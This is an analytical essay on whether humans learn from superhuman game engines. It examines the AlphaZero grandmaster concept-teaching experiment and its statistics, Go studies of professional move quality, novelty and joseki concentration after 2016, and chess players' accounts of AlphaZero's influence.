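One grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for a concept before studying it and two of four afterwards. The concept, which underlies the move 9. Bg5, is to use the opponent's weaknesses for long-term and preventive purposes, often by moving one's own pieces to better squares.

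Chess notation names a square by its column, a to h from White's left, and its row, 1 to 8 from White's side. In the first puzzle, the grandmaster chose the natural bishop move 9. Be3. AlphaZero first moves the bishop to g5, which provokes Black to push a pawn to h6, and then moves the bishop to e3.

The weakness matters in the following line. Black castles, which puts the king behind that pawn. The two sides exchange knights in the centre, and White's queen captures a pawn on d4. Black's other knight then moves to g4, opening a bishop's attack on the queen. Instead of saving the queen, White captures the knight with a pawn. After Black's bishop takes the queen and White takes the bishop, White has only a knight and a bishop for the queen, but has time to bring out more pieces while Black's king remains exposed.

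*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* adds a simpler reason for the move. After 9. Be3, Black can exchange a knight on f3, move the other knight to the edge of the board and advance a pawn to f5, reaching a good position. That advance is weaker once Black has a pawn on h6. A player could understand this reason without calculating the queen sacrifice, and would have a better chance of using it in other games.

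In another puzzle for the concept, AlphaZero plays 21. Qd2, moving the queen to a modest square near its own king. The purpose becomes clear only five moves later, when White advances a pawn to b4, giving up the pawn and part of the king's shelter. Black's queen takes the pawn with check, and White's king moves into the corner. White then gives up another pawn and a knight, and moves the queen to b2, on the column the b-pawn has left. The paper's line ends at move 32 with White better.

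The grandmaster missed this move too. After seeing AlphaZero's line, the player called 21. Qd2 "a useful move as it stops Ne4 and protects f4", meaning that it keeps a black knight off a good square and guards a pawn. The player also saw that the queen would be well placed for the later push to b4, but called that push "not natural". So the player could explain the queen move with familiar ideas, but found the plan it prepared unusual.

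In the third phase, the same grandmaster found 24. Bb3 in one new puzzle and 22…Bc6, a move for Black, in another. Both are quiet bishop moves, meaning they neither capture nor give check. They fit the description of the concept, but they also fit a much simpler lesson, that the answer in these puzzles tends to be a quiet move that improves a piece.

The improvement from zero to two could also be luck. Across both phases, the grandmasters solved 37 of 103 puzzles, or 36%. Suppose studying had no effect and every puzzle had a 36% chance of a correct answer. A player would then miss all four puzzles on a concept 17% of the time and solve at least two of the next four 45% of the time. Both would happen for about 8% of concepts, or about one of the 13 in the experiment.

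### A concept that a player did not learn

The preprint also discusses a concept about space that a player did not learn. Pawns further up the board leave the opponent's pieces fewer good squares, but pawns can't move backwards, so every advance leaves the squares behind it with less protection. In one puzzle, the grandmaster rejected AlphaZero's move, 18. a4, which advances the pawn on the left edge of the board.

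Space is a standard topic in chess books, and a player who considers 18. a4 and rejects it has seen the idea. The player and AlphaZero differed on whether the extra space outweighed the drawbacks in this position. Four examples may be too few to teach that kind of judgement, because the student has to learn when extra space outweighs the drawbacks, and the moves alone don't show how AlphaZero evaluated those drawbacks.

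### Why grandmasters miss these moves

The preprint's explanation is that AlphaZero never learned human rules of thumb for the opening. Players learn early to bring out their pieces, fight for the centre and protect the king, and these rules influence which moves they consider. In the final paper, Schut and colleagues extend this explanation to the whole game. They suggest that people have fixed expectations about which ideas belong in which positions, while AlphaZero combines ideas more freely, gives less weight to material and switches more easily from one side of the board to the other.

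This fits 9. Bg5 fairly well. Both bishop moves bring out a piece, but AlphaZero's move breaks the common advice not to move the same piece twice in the opening. The bishop needs two moves to reach e3, but White loses no time because Black also uses a move on the pawn. A player who follows the advice automatically may never notice this.

However, AlphaZero has strong habits of its own. For example, some of its training runs developed a firm preference for the Berlin defence, and others developed a firm preference against it. AlphaZero may therefore have different rules of thumb from humans rather than none, and some of its preferences may be no better than human ones.

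Schut and colleagues also note that AlphaZero learned to find the best move against an opponent as strong as itself, while grandmasters play against people who get tired, run short of time and make mistakes. A grandmaster may therefore prefer a move that sets more problems for a human opponent, and some of the players' answers that were counted as wrong could be good choices in a real game.

People also can't calculate as far as an engine. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) concludes that the move sequences engines recommend are often more than most players can handle, especially non-experts. Grandmasters can follow much more, but the assessment of 9. Bg5 still depends on a queen sacrifice four moves later, and that of 21. Qd2 on a plan more than ten moves long. For this reason, *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* questions how much the players learned about concepts.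 If they missed the moves because they overlooked something deep in a variation, an hour with AlphaZero's solutions would not have improved their calculation much, and the higher scores would need another explanation.

### How strong the numbers are

A pooled test gives the most favourable view. If studying made no difference, the 37 correct answers should be scattered at random among the 103 attempts. The probability that exactly k of them fall among the 52 attempts before studying is

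P(k) = C(52, k) · C(51, 37 − k) / C(103, 37)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. The players had 13 correct answers before studying. Fisher's exact test adds up the probabilities of this split and all splits that are no more likely, and gives a p-value of about 0.02. If studying had no effect, a result at least this uneven would therefore appear about once in 40 experiments. With 7 of 16 for Grandmaster 4, the p-value is about 0.04. Without Grandmaster 1, it rises to 0.17.

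This test treats the 103 answers as independent, but a player who is tired or misunderstands the task may do badly on a whole set of puzzles. Counting concepts is safer. Eight of the 13 concepts improved, three stayed the same and two got worse. If improvement and decline were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would occur about 11% of the time. Counting players is stricter still. All four would change in the same direction by chance one time in eight, so this kind of test could never have reached the usual 5% threshold.

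Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. The average is correct (11/13 = 0.85), but the standard error seems too small. In the set of changes with the least spread that fits the published counts, scores rose by two puzzles on five concepts, rose by one on three, stayed the same on three and fell by one on two. These changes have a standard deviation of 1.14, and dividing by √13 gives a standard error of 0.32. The average gain is therefore at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, rather than the seven implied by the reported standard error. The p-value is at best about 0.02, similar to that of the pooled test.

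The counts provide some evidence that scores rose by more than chance, but they are far less conclusive than the printed standard error suggests, and they don't show why the scores rose.

### No group that went untaught

The puzzles after the lesson might have been easier. The researchers assigned puzzles to phases at random, so they did not systematically favour the later phase, but with so few puzzles per concept, the phases could still differ in difficulty by chance. If four of a concept's eight puzzles are easy and four are hard, a random division puts two easy ones in each phase only 36 times in 70, so one phase is easier than the other about half the time. The p-values already allow for this kind of chance.

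The results don't account for the order of the phases. Every player solved one set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions and then solved the other set. By the third phase, the players had practised on a dozen or more puzzles of this type and knew what the researchers were looking for. They may also have put in more effort. The experiment had no control group of grandmasters who solved both sets without seeing AlphaZero's lines, and such players might have improved too.

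The researchers had a comparison group for their network students but not for the grandmasters. Time was short and they wanted to try as many concepts as possible, so they gave each grandmaster a different set. Because only one grandmaster studied each concept, it is unclear whether a low score means the concept is hard in general or was hard only for that player.

Schut and colleagues acknowledge several of these problems, including differences in puzzle difficulty and the possibility that players overthink. They also mention that the lesson may have primed players to look for complicated, counterintuitive moves in general, without teaching them the specific concepts, but argue that players at this level routinely look for such moves anyway.

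That answer is not very convincing. Using their usual methods before the lesson, the players found AlphaZero's move for an accepted reason in only a quarter of the puzzles. After studying 12 or 16 solutions, a player knows that the obvious capture or attack is probably wrong, and world-class competitors would probably use that information.

### When AlphaZero's move counts as the right answer

Matching AlphaZero's move is also a poor measure of good play in some positions. The preprint describes puzzles in which AlphaZero's choice was not the only good move, including 58…g4 and 65. Rd1. A grandmaster who played a different good move would have been marked wrong. This would lower scores in both phases, so it doesn't create an improvement by itself. But a player who learned to guess which of two equally good moves AlphaZero prefers would score higher without playing any better.

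Researchers could use another engine to estimate how much each of the grandmasters' moves reduced their chance of winning. This could show whether the players chose better moves after the lesson or only moves more like AlphaZero's. But outsiders can't run this check on the existing answers, because Schut and colleagues withheld the individual solutions to protect the players' privacy.

### Learning a concept or learning AlphaZero's style

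AlphaZero's general style could be worth learning. For example, a grandmaster would benefit from the habit of checking quiet regrouping moves before launching an attack, if such moves are often best. But a selection of AlphaZero's surprising games might have taught the same habit without concept vectors, and players have been studying such games since 2017.

Part of the grandmasters' gain may well have had nothing to do with the particular concept they studied. The prototypes of one concept also helped the network students with random positions, and the same may be true of people.

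The players called AlphaZero's ideas "clever" and "something new", and one described a solution as a "very nice idea which is hard to spot". These comments suggest that they understood the ideas once they saw them, which is meaningful because a world champion might have found the moves pointless. The comments don't show that the players could recognise the same concept in a new position. The players also knew that the program was much stronger than they were, so they had reason to look for merit in its choices.

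### What the researchers claim

The final paper states the result more strongly in its abstract than in its body. The abstract reports that the new knowledge "can be transferred to human experts" and that machine-guided teaching is possible at the highest human level. In the body, Schut and colleagues describe the experiment as a proof of concept and say that they would need a larger study to draw statistical conclusions. An abstract on the website of Schut's research group at Oxford also calls the experiment a "preliminary human study".

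The experiment showed that the whole procedure can work in practice. A calculation on a network's activations produced chess positions that four grandmasters found interesting and partly learned to solve. It is still unclear whether the grandmasters learned the concepts themselves.

The players solved puzzles that the researchers had selected to show particular concepts. Nobody tested them again weeks later or examined their tournament games, so the experiment didn't measure whether their own play improved. In a game, a player also has to notice that a position calls for an unusual idea, while a player given a puzzle already knows that it does. A post on the forum LessWrong, *unsupervised methods for concept discovery in alphazero*, goes further than the researchers did when it summarises the finding as showing that grandmasters can improve their own play by watching AlphaZero.

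### An experiment that would settle the matter

*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) shows how to include the missing comparison. Participants learned two basic chess tactics, forks and pins, from recommended moves and then took a test. Depending on the condition, the moves came with no explanation, a placebo that looked like an explanation but carried no useful information, or a real explanation. If the real explanation had helped no more than the placebo, the researchers would have known that its content made no difference.

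A good placebo for AlphaZero's concepts would be AlphaZero's solutions to puzzles on other concepts. For example, researchers could divide six concepts into sets A and B. Half of the grandmasters would study solutions for set A and the other half for set B. Everyone would then solve the same new puzzles from both sets, in mixed order.

If the players learn specific concepts, they will do better on the set they studied. If they learn only AlphaZero's style, or get used to the format, they should do about equally well on both. Puzzle difficulty would no longer be a problem because both groups would solve the same puzzles. However, if the two sets overlap, studying A will also help with B, and the difference between the scores will understate what the players learned.

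The number of players needed depends on how much of the gain is specific. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates p₁ and p₂ at the 5% level, researchers need about

n = 7.84 · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

answers in each condition. If players solved 47% of puzzles on concepts they had studied and 25% on the others, as in the original before-and-after comparison, n would be about 71. With 12 puzzles per player in each condition, six grandmasters would be enough. If half of the gain came from general habits, so that the rates were 47% and 36%, n would be about 310, which takes 26 grandmasters. Both figures assume independent answers, so a real study should plan for more.

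Researchers could separate recognition from calculation by asking for a short list of candidate moves after 30 seconds, before the player can calculate much. If AlphaZero's move appeared on that list more often for concepts the player had studied than for other concepts, the lesson would have changed what the player notices. The scorers should not know which concepts each player studied. A second test a month later would measure retention, and playing the positions out against an engine would show whether the player could carry out the plan.

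Schut and colleagues suggest giving players more time and letting them try their own moves against AlphaZero. A grandmaster who rejected 18. a4 could then play the alternative and see how AlphaZero responds. This would probably teach players more than a fixed set of lines, but it would make it harder to tell which part of the lesson had worked.

### Follow-up since 2023

As of October 2026, the experiment appears to have no published replication or formal reply. Part of it would be fairly easy to replicate. The researchers published all the puzzles they used, so another group could give both sets to strong players who have not seen AlphaZero's solutions. That would show whether the later puzzles were easier and how much players improve with practice alone. Finding further concepts in AlphaZero is harder for outsiders because its code and games are proprietary, though they could apply the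 method to an open engine such as Leela Chess Zero.

Research on teaching chess with AI has become more practical. *Discovering High-Quality Chess Puzzles with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the work of Schut and colleagues pioneering and notes that few studies have tried to use the knowledge in game-playing programs to teach people. Its method learns from records of people solving puzzles on Chess.com and selects puzzles that should help a player improve. It addresses which examples teach best, which the grandmaster experiment did not examine, but its players are learning chess ideas that other people already know.

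## What decades of professional Go games show

Professional Go offers far more data than the experiment with AlphaZero's concepts, which produced 103 puzzle answers from four grandmasters. Archives record every move of more than 100,000 games, so researchers can have an engine score moves from before and after 2017, when professionals began to train heavily with engines. By the engine's standards, professionals now play roughly the first 50 moves of a game better, but there is little sign of improvement in later moves. The main dispute is whether players understand the ideas behind the engines' opening moves or have mostly memorised the moves.

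### Scoring 5.8 million moves

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, scored more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They used only the first 60 moves of each game, because earlier work had found that players improved mainly there. For every position, KataGo chose its own move and estimated the player's winning chances after that move and after the one the player made. At 10,000 simulated continuations per decision, this came to about 58 billion. The score for a move is

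decision quality = 100 − (W_engine − W_player)

where both W's are winning chances in percent. If KataGo gives the player a 54% chance after its own choice and 51.5% after the player's move, the decision quality is 100 − 2.5 = 97.5. A move that matches KataGo's scores 100, and about 40% of the professionals' moves did.

The researchers then estimated how quality changed from year to year, with a separate baseline for each player. Quality hardly changed between 1950 and 2016, which surprised them, and rose sharply after 2016–17. When they analysed individual moves, they found a rise of about 0.6 percentage points for most of them.

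Professional play may have improved during the 66 years before 2016, even though the line is flat. Each player is compared with their own baseline, so the line wouldn't rise if each generation started out stronger than the last but didn't improve during its career. The sudden rise is harder to explain by differences between generations, because it means that players did better than they had before.

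The professionals' gain of 0.6 percentage points per move adds up to very roughly 18 percentage points over the first 60 moves, since each player makes 30 of them. White moves second and receives extra points as compensation. In the blog post *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, a competitive Go player's engine gives White a 44% chance of winning from an empty board with 6.5 extra points and 60% with 7.5. One point of territory is therefore worth about 16 percentage points early in an even game, and the professionals' improvement over 60 moves is worth about that much.

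### New moves and better moves

Shin and colleagues also wanted to know whether players had become more willing to try something new. They define a novel move as the first move in a game that creates a sequence not found in any earlier game in the database. If the first nine moves have occurred before in the same order and the tenth makes the sequence new, the tenth is the novel move. Each game then gets a score,

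novelty index = 60 − number of the novel move

so this game scores 50, and a game that stays on known paths until move 15 scores 45.

The index fell for decades. This was expected because the collection of known sequences keeps growing, so players have to go further to leave it. But the index jumped after 2016–17, as players left known sequences earlier even though there were more to follow.

The quality of novel moves also changed. The researchers' regression gives these averages, in percentage points relative to other moves before 2016–17:

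| | Before superhuman engines | After |
|---|---|---|
| Novel moves | −0.61 | +0.50 |
| All other moves | 0 | +0.60 |

Novel moves used to be clearly worse than other moves. They have since improved more, by 1.11 points compared with 0.60, but are still about 0.09 points worse on average. Scientific American's *AI’s Victories in Go Inspire Better Human Game Playing* reports that novel moves now contribute more to decision quality than known ones, which fits their larger improvement but not their average quality.

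These figures don't support the suggestion in the paper's title that engines improved human play "by increasing novelty". Under this definition, each game has only one novel move, so only about one in 60 of the moves analysed is novel. Novel moves improved more than other moves, but they account for only about 3% of the total rise in quality. Novelty could still matter indirectly, for example if players who experiment more also learn more. Shin and colleagues leave open whether the increase in novelty caused any of the improvement.

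### AlphaGo's games or open engines?

Players gained access to engines in stages, although the 2023 study treats 2016 and 2017 as a single turning point. After AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, they could study its moves by replaying its games. From October 2017, they could run Leela Zero, an open-source engine, themselves. Programs such as Lizzie displayed Leela Zero's candidate moves, the winning chances after each and the likely continuation. Players could also enter a move of their own and see how much it lowered their winning chances.

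*Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020) compared these stages using about 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals from January 2014 to March 2020, evaluated by Leela Zero. Its measure, the Human–AI gap, is the difference in winning chances between the engine's move and the player's, which equals 100 minus decision quality. The gap averaged 3.49 points. It barely changed in the year and a half after AlphaGo's victory, then fell markedly once Leela Zero was available.

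To test whether access to engines caused the fall, the study used South Korea's compulsory military service, which lasts 18 to 24 months. Conscripts had neither the time nor the computers to study with engines. The study compared players who spent at least six months of the engine era in the military with players who weren't serving. After October 2017, the gap in the first 50 moves fell by 0.28 points more for players with access (standard error 0.09). Between March 2016 and October 2017, the difference was only 0.08 points (standard error 0.13).

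This is the best evidence that engines caused the improvement, since both groups lived through the same period. Military service itself might make people play worse, so the researchers looked at players who served in 2015, before AlphaGo, and found no significant effect. But conscripts could play at most one tournament game a month, so after 2017 they also missed chances to pick up the new openings from opponents who had studied with engines. The 2015 check can't rule out this explanation, because there were no such openings to learn then.

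Shin and colleagues conclude that professionals learned little from AlphaGo's actions and improved only when they could observe an engine's "reasoning processes". The evidence for this sharp contrast is weaker than it looks. The two estimates, 0.28 and 0.08, differ by 0.20, but the standard error of that difference would be about 0.16 if the estimates were independent, so chance could easily produce it. Players had also had longer to absorb AlphaGo's ideas by the later period.

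Even if open engines did make the difference, players may have benefited from quick feedback rather than from seeing the engines' reasoning. AlphaGo's games covered only the positions that arose in them, while a player with Leela Zero could get an answer for any position, including every mistake in their own recent games. Quick feedback on thousands of positions might help even players who never looked at the engine's expected continuations. Those continuations also show what the engine would play but not why, so players still had to work out the reasons themselves.

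The date is also somewhat uncertain. An earlier program, Leela, became public in February 2017, and other researchers treat that as when professionals gained access to a superhuman engine. If they are right, players had such an engine for eight months before October 2017 and showed little improvement. They may have needed that time to learn how to use it.

### Fewer large mistakes

*How does artificial intelligence improve human decision-making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) uses the February date. It analyses 749,190 moves by 1,241 professionals in 24,973 games from 2015 to 2019. This is exactly 30 moves per game, while a full game lasts around 240, so the figures apparently cover a fixed part of each game, presumably the opening.

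Before Leela's release, a professional's move was on average 2.47 percentage points worse than the engine's best move. Afterwards the gap shrank by 0.756 percentage points, or about 30%. Players also chose the engine's first suggestion more often. Tournament rules ban engines during play, so the players must have either memorised moves or learned something more general.

Choi and colleagues count a move as an error if it leaves the player's winning chance at least 10 percentage points lower than it was after the previous move. They call the biggest drop in a game its "critical mistake". They found that players improved mainly by making fewer errors and by making their worst mistake less severe. Fewer errors are partly another description of a smaller average gap, but the finding does show where the improvement came from, since many slightly better moves could have produced the same average.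 It is also more useful for a player to know which moves lose a game's worth of advantage at once.

The improvement was largest early in the game. Younger players improved more than older ones, which the researchers attribute to their greater openness to engines and skill in using them. Players at all levels improved, and weaker professionals gained most. This makes sense if engines gave everyone access to analysis that had been available mainly to players who trained with the best. Weaker players also had more errors to eliminate.

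### Memory or understanding

An opening idea from AlphaGo shows why it is hard to tell what players have learned. The 3-3 point lies three lines from both edges of a corner. Invading there early secures the corner, but players had long thought the standard sequence unsuitable for the opening because it gives the opponent too much influence over the rest of the board. DeepMind explains that AlphaGo leaves out some of the usual exchanges. This makes the corner slightly less secure, but the opponent gains only moderate influence, and the invader can return later or escape along the side. Professionals soon discussed the idea, and at least one tried it in an official game. A player could memorise this sequence or could understand the principle that it is often better to delay exchanges that strengthen the opponent. Only a player who understands the principle could apply it in an unfamiliar position.

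In 2023, Shin and colleagues ran several tests to see whether memorisation could explain their results. When they removed every move that matched KataGo's first choice, the quality of the remaining 60% had still risen. Players' replies to opponents who had just departed from KataGo's preferred line had also improved, even though a player who had only memorised that line would have no prepared answer.

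The researchers also found that players improved in moves 21 to 50. By move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence that didn't appear in any earlier game, so the researchers argued that players could not have memorised the right moves and that the improvement must come from better judgement.

*Can superhuman AI help us improve?* objects that this misunderstands how people memorise Go. Chess players learn whole positions, but Go players learn joseki, standard sequences for a single corner. Early in the game the corners hardly affect each other, so the whole board can be new while every corner is familiar. In one practice game, move 7 produced a position not found in a database of 80,000 games, but by move 36 both players had still made only moves they had memorised for that part of the board.

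The arithmetic supports this objection. Suppose two players know only five joseki, each eight moves long, and complete one corner before starting the next. They can choose joseki for the four corners in 5⁴ = 625 ways and play the corners in 24 orders. That gives 15,000 different sequences of 32 moves without either player thinking of a new move.

The other tests have similar weaknesses. According to the blog post, the early game usually offers more than ten moves that are about equally good, and strong players know many of them. A player who doesn't play KataGo's first choice may be playing another memorised move, and the opponent may have memorised the reply.

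Shin and colleagues also checked whether the novel moves came from engines. They added 600,000 moves from simulated engine games to their database, dated just before superhuman engines arrived, and recalculated the novelty index. The trend hardly changed. But at 60 moves per game, this is only about 10,000 games, and more than half of professional games already become new before move 10. A player could copy a corner sequence from an engine without repeating any of those simulated games from the first move.

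The tests therefore rule out the idea that players memorised complete openings, but they provide little evidence about whether players memorised corner sequences. How professionals use their time suggests that they prepare these sequences. *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) found that after engines became available, players spent less time on standard corner patterns and more on later moves, for which they could not prepare.

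Still, memory probably isn't the whole explanation. A player who knows five joseki has to judge which one suits the stones in the neighbouring corners. By the blog's estimate, a typical tournament game involves five to ten real decisions before move 60. If engines improved those decisions, average quality would rise, but the published averages can't separate this effect from better memory.

A fairer test would define novelty for each corner separately. Researchers could find the first move that makes a corner sequence new compared with both human games and a large collection of engine games, then score the reply. If replies to these moves had also improved since 2017, players would have learned more than the sequences themselves.

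### After move 50

Memorised sequences should matter less as the game goes on, so results by move number help show whether professionals understand what they learned from the engines. In the 2020 study, the Human–AI gap shrank in moves 1 to 50 after open engines were released, but the before and after curves overlap in moves 51 to 140. The 2023 study reports improvement up to move 50 and doesn't claim any for moves 51 to 60. According to the blog post, the most important decisions usually come after move 60. Its author concludes that professionals have learned to copy the engines' patterns but don't understand them well enough to play better later in the game.

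This is what one would expect if players had mainly memorised openings, but it could also mean that general ideas are harder to learn for the middle of the game. According to the 2020 study, middlegame positions are very complicated and have little in common across games, so a player rarely gets to practise the same idea twice.

The flat result may also hide some improvement, because winning chances are an uneven scale. Suppose the winning chance W depends on a player's expected lead s, in points of territory, as

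W = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.65s))

With this formula, one point changes the winning chance by about as much as in the blog's example. A one-point mistake lowers a 50% chance by about 16 percentage points but a 10% chance by only 4 or 5. If players make fewer mistakes in the opening, more games should still be close at move 50. The same middlegame mistakes would then lower winning chances more, so the gap could stay constant even though players were losing fewer points of territory. Measuring mistakes in points would avoid this problem.

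Middlegame positions may also have become harder. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) measures how strongly different parts of the board depend on each other. The researchers used KataGo to predict who would end up controlling each point, then placed a stone at random and recorded how the predictions changed. They repeated this many times and counted two areas as linked if their predictions tended to change together. They put the strengths of the links, adjusted for distance, size and how exposed the stones are, in a table W. Their measure of "strategic tension" is the largest eigenvalue of W, λ₁, which grows when many areas are strongly linked at once. For example, two areas joined by a link of strength 1 give λ₁ = 1, while three areas all joined to one another by such links give λ₁ = 2.

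They applied this to the first 200 moves of professional games from 1980 to 2026. Tension was higher after 2016 than before, especially around the middle of the game, and close to the level in games played by Leela Zero. Professionals now seem to leave more fights unresolved and manage several at once. Memorised corner sequences don't easily explain this, because the change continues long after players run out of prepared moves.

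Random moves produce more tension than professional play, and beginners' games have more of it than masters' games, so high tension alone is not a sign of skill. Cerioli and colleagues distinguish modern professionals from beginners by the distance between successive moves and the number of stones captured. On these measures, the professionals are close to the engines.

Higher tension could help explain why middlegame decision quality hasn't improved. If players now face harder positions but make mistakes of the same size, they have become better at handling those positions. But in games that were still balanced, Cerioli and colleagues found that human error rates rose steadily through the late middlegame, while engine error rates stayed low. Professionals may have adopted a more demanding style without fully mastering it.

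The timing also makes it uncertain how much of this style came from engines. Tension was stable from 1980 to 2007 and began to rise after 2008, eight years before AlphaGo's victory. Cerioli and colleagues note that this rise coincides with early programs based on tree search, such as Crazy Stone. But those programs were much weaker than professionals, so professionals seem unlikely to have learned a new style from them. Tension rose faster after AlphaGo and was highest in 2016–2019, so engines may have strengthened a trend that people had started.

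The claim that professionals haven't improved after move 50 also rests mainly on the 2020 study, which covers only Korean players and less than two and a half years with open engines. Players would probably learn openings first, since they can use them in almost every game. The same study provides little evidence about the end of the game, because a difference in scoring rules made the engine's evaluations there unreliable.

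### An engine as judge

All the studies of move quality use an engine to score players who have trained with engines. For example, Leela Zero scored the moves of professionals who may have been studying with it. As in the grandmaster experiment, players can score higher simply by copying an engine's choices between equally good moves.

The problem is less serious for large differences. KataGo and Leela Zero are much stronger than any person, so a move they rate 10 points worse than another is very probably a mistake. The finding that players make fewer errors of this size is therefore more convincing than the rise in the average or the more frequent agreement with the engine's first choice.

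In 2020, Shin and colleagues checked their measure against game results. Winners had an average gap of 3.43 points and losers 3.88. This shows that the engine's judgements are related to winning, but the relationship is partly automatic. Both players start with similar chances of winning and the loser ends with none, so the loser must have given away more during the game.

A case of cheating provided another test of the measure. In September 2020, a 13-year-old professional consulted an engine during an online tournament game, and she later confessed. Her average gap over the first 50 moves was 1.02 points in that game and 2.35 in her others. The measure detected the engine's help, but the case also shows its limits. Her small gap reflected the engine's skill, and a player who recites memorised engine moves would score just as well.

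A move that an engine rates higher may also not be better for a person, because the engine rates moves as if the player will continue as well as it would. A professional who copies the engine's move without understanding the follow-up might do better with a slightly weaker move that leads to a familiar position. The blog post's complaint is essentially that players have learned the engines' first moves without learning how to continue.

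### Fewer patterns in the corners

If players learn from the same engines, they may start to play alike. In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi and colleagues studied this in nearly 70,000 professional games from 2003 to 2021. They looked at the first corner where the players fought and recorded the first eight alternating moves there as a pattern. This gave them 80,952 patterns from 52,507 games.

The pattern that became the most popular after 2017 had almost never appeared before. Its share soon reached 18.7%. The four most common patterns of each year had together accounted for 8–13% of the total for about 15 years, and their share then rose to as much as 37%. The researchers also calculated the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, a standard measure of concentration,

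HHI = Σ sᵢ²

where sᵢ is the share of pattern i. If 200 patterns are equally common, the index is 200 × 0.005² = 0.005. With 20 equally common patterns, it is 0.05. The index rose from about 0.005 to 0.05 after engines became available, so the effective variety of corner patterns fell by about 90%.

The rise in concentration is compatible with the rise in novelty that Shin and colleagues found. Their novelty index compares a whole-board sequence with all earlier games, while the concentration index compares corner patterns within a single year. If many players adopt the same new corner pattern, their games will differ from past games and resemble each other, so both measures will rise. After 2017, professionals apparently moved together from a large set of old patterns to a small set of new ones.

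The new patterns are better by the engine's standards, since they leave the two players closer to equal chances, which is the purpose of a joseki. Players may therefore have lost variety partly by discarding bad moves. But the engines also rate many early moves as about equally good, so quality alone probably doesn't explain why players chose so few of them. Players may also have settled on a small number of patterns because these are easier to prepare for when everyone else plays them too.

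The best players changed most. In 2021, the ten most common patterns made up 66.8% of those that the top tenth of professionals played, compared with 52.6% for the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues suggest that top players understand the engines' moves better, know how to continue after them, and have no stronger human teachers. Their other study found that weaker players improved the quality of their decisions most. Both findings can be true because strong players may adopt more of the engines' openings but have fewer mistakes to correct.

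The result for top players doesn't show that they understand the new patterns better, because they may just prepare more or face opponents who punish outdated openings. If understanding were the reason, we would expect them to vary the patterns more confidently, at least where engines offer several equally good options.

Professionals deferred to authority before there were strong engines. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) describes a move that became popular in the early 1990s and had a respectable winning record. In 1996 Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the twentieth century, called it poor, and it soon disappeared from professional games. Engines now have similar authority, but players can consult them about every move.

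Beheim analysed 118,348 games between people from 1600 to 2024 and found that engines had only a modest, short-lived effect on opening choices. This contrasts with Choi and colleagues' findings partly because Beheim looked at the first two moves of the game, for which players have long used only a few points near the corners. Engines can greatly change how people play the next eight moves in a corner without changing those first two.

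He also links the recent decline in variety to players moving from many small groups into a few large ones. When people mostly meet the same opponents and study the same games, ideas spread quickly and local habits disappear. This could have made it easier for the engines' openings to spread. It is unlikely to explain the sudden change in corner patterns by itself, because the concentration of those patterns had been stable for about 15 years while the internet was already making professional Go more connected.

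## What chess records and players' accounts show

Chess professionals had already trained for years with engines stronger than themselves when AlphaZero appeared, so its influence is harder to isolate than AlphaGo's influence on Go. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* explains that the earlier engines relied on human knowledge and beat people by examining far more variations. AlphaZero's games looked different, but DeepMind published ten of them in December 2017 and 200 more a year later, and never released the program. Peter Heine Nielsen, who heads Magnus Carlsen's analytical team, compares the first release to friendly aliens landing in London, looking round and leaving. Nielsen (2019) recalls in *When Magnus met AlphaZero* that players kept preparing with Stockfish because they had nothing else.

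### Ideas that analysts found by hand

For *Game Changer*, Sadler and Regan had access to DeepMind's team and many unpublished games. They formed explanations of AlphaZero's style and asked the team to run experiments to test them. The book's themes include outposts (squares where enemy pawns can't chase a piece away), active pieces, attacks on squares of one colour around the king, and the advance of the rook's pawn (the pawn at the edge of the board).

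The book also reports that AlphaZero gives more weight than traditional engines to "king mobility", the number of squares a king can move to. Some of this follows from AlphaZero usually winning, because a checkmated king has no moves. But AlphaZero also keeps more squares free around its own king in the opening, when neither side is close to winning.

Carlsen, then world champion, used several of these ideas against Shakhriyar Mamedyarov in Stavanger in June 2019. Mamedyarov, playing Black, had castled, and his bishop stood on g7 in front of his king. Carlsen let Mamedyarov's queen take a pawn on the other side of the board and advanced his h-pawn from h2 to h6 in three moves. The bishop retreated to the corner, h8, and Carlsen then blocked its diagonal by pushing a pawn to e5.

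Black's king on g8 now had no legal move. Black's own pieces and pawns occupied four of the five neighbouring squares, and the white pawn on h6 guarded the fifth, g7. Black could try to free the position by advancing the f-pawn, but that would often allow a deadly check along the diagonal from a2 to g8. Meanwhile, White could slowly prepare an attack. Nielsen considers Black strategically lost, even though Black had an extra pawn and faced no immediate threat. Mamedyarov nevertheless drew the game after 46 moves.

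AlphaZero had played the same way in one of the test games for *Game Changer*. It advanced its pawn to h6 after the queens had left the board, when most players would no longer expect an attack on the king. A pawn on h6 can therefore restrict a king for the rest of the game, not just during an attack, and this may be worth a pawn elsewhere.

Examples collected by hand are weak evidence of why AlphaZero wins, because it wins so often that almost any habit can look like the reason. Its style is also less uniformly aggressive than its famous games suggest. Nielsen notes that it tends to play the very solid Berlin defence as Black. He concludes that AlphaZero, like Carlsen, does whatever works, whether that means sacrificing material or defending patiently.

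### What Carlsen said he learned

At a press conference in June 2019, Carlsen said, "In essence I have become a very different player in terms of style". He credited AlphaZero and the grandmaster Daniil Dubov. This is unusually direct testimony from a top player, but Carlsen didn't say how much he owed to each influence.

In another of Nielsen's examples, Carlsen played Levon Aronian in Zagreb and reached a position in which White had always castled kingside, behind three pawns. Carlsen castled queenside instead, where his king had less shelter but four available squares, compared with two for Black's king. This also left him free to attack on the other side. Aronian defended well and drew. Nielsen claims only that castling queenside is playable and leads to a more complex fight, not that it is better than the usual move.

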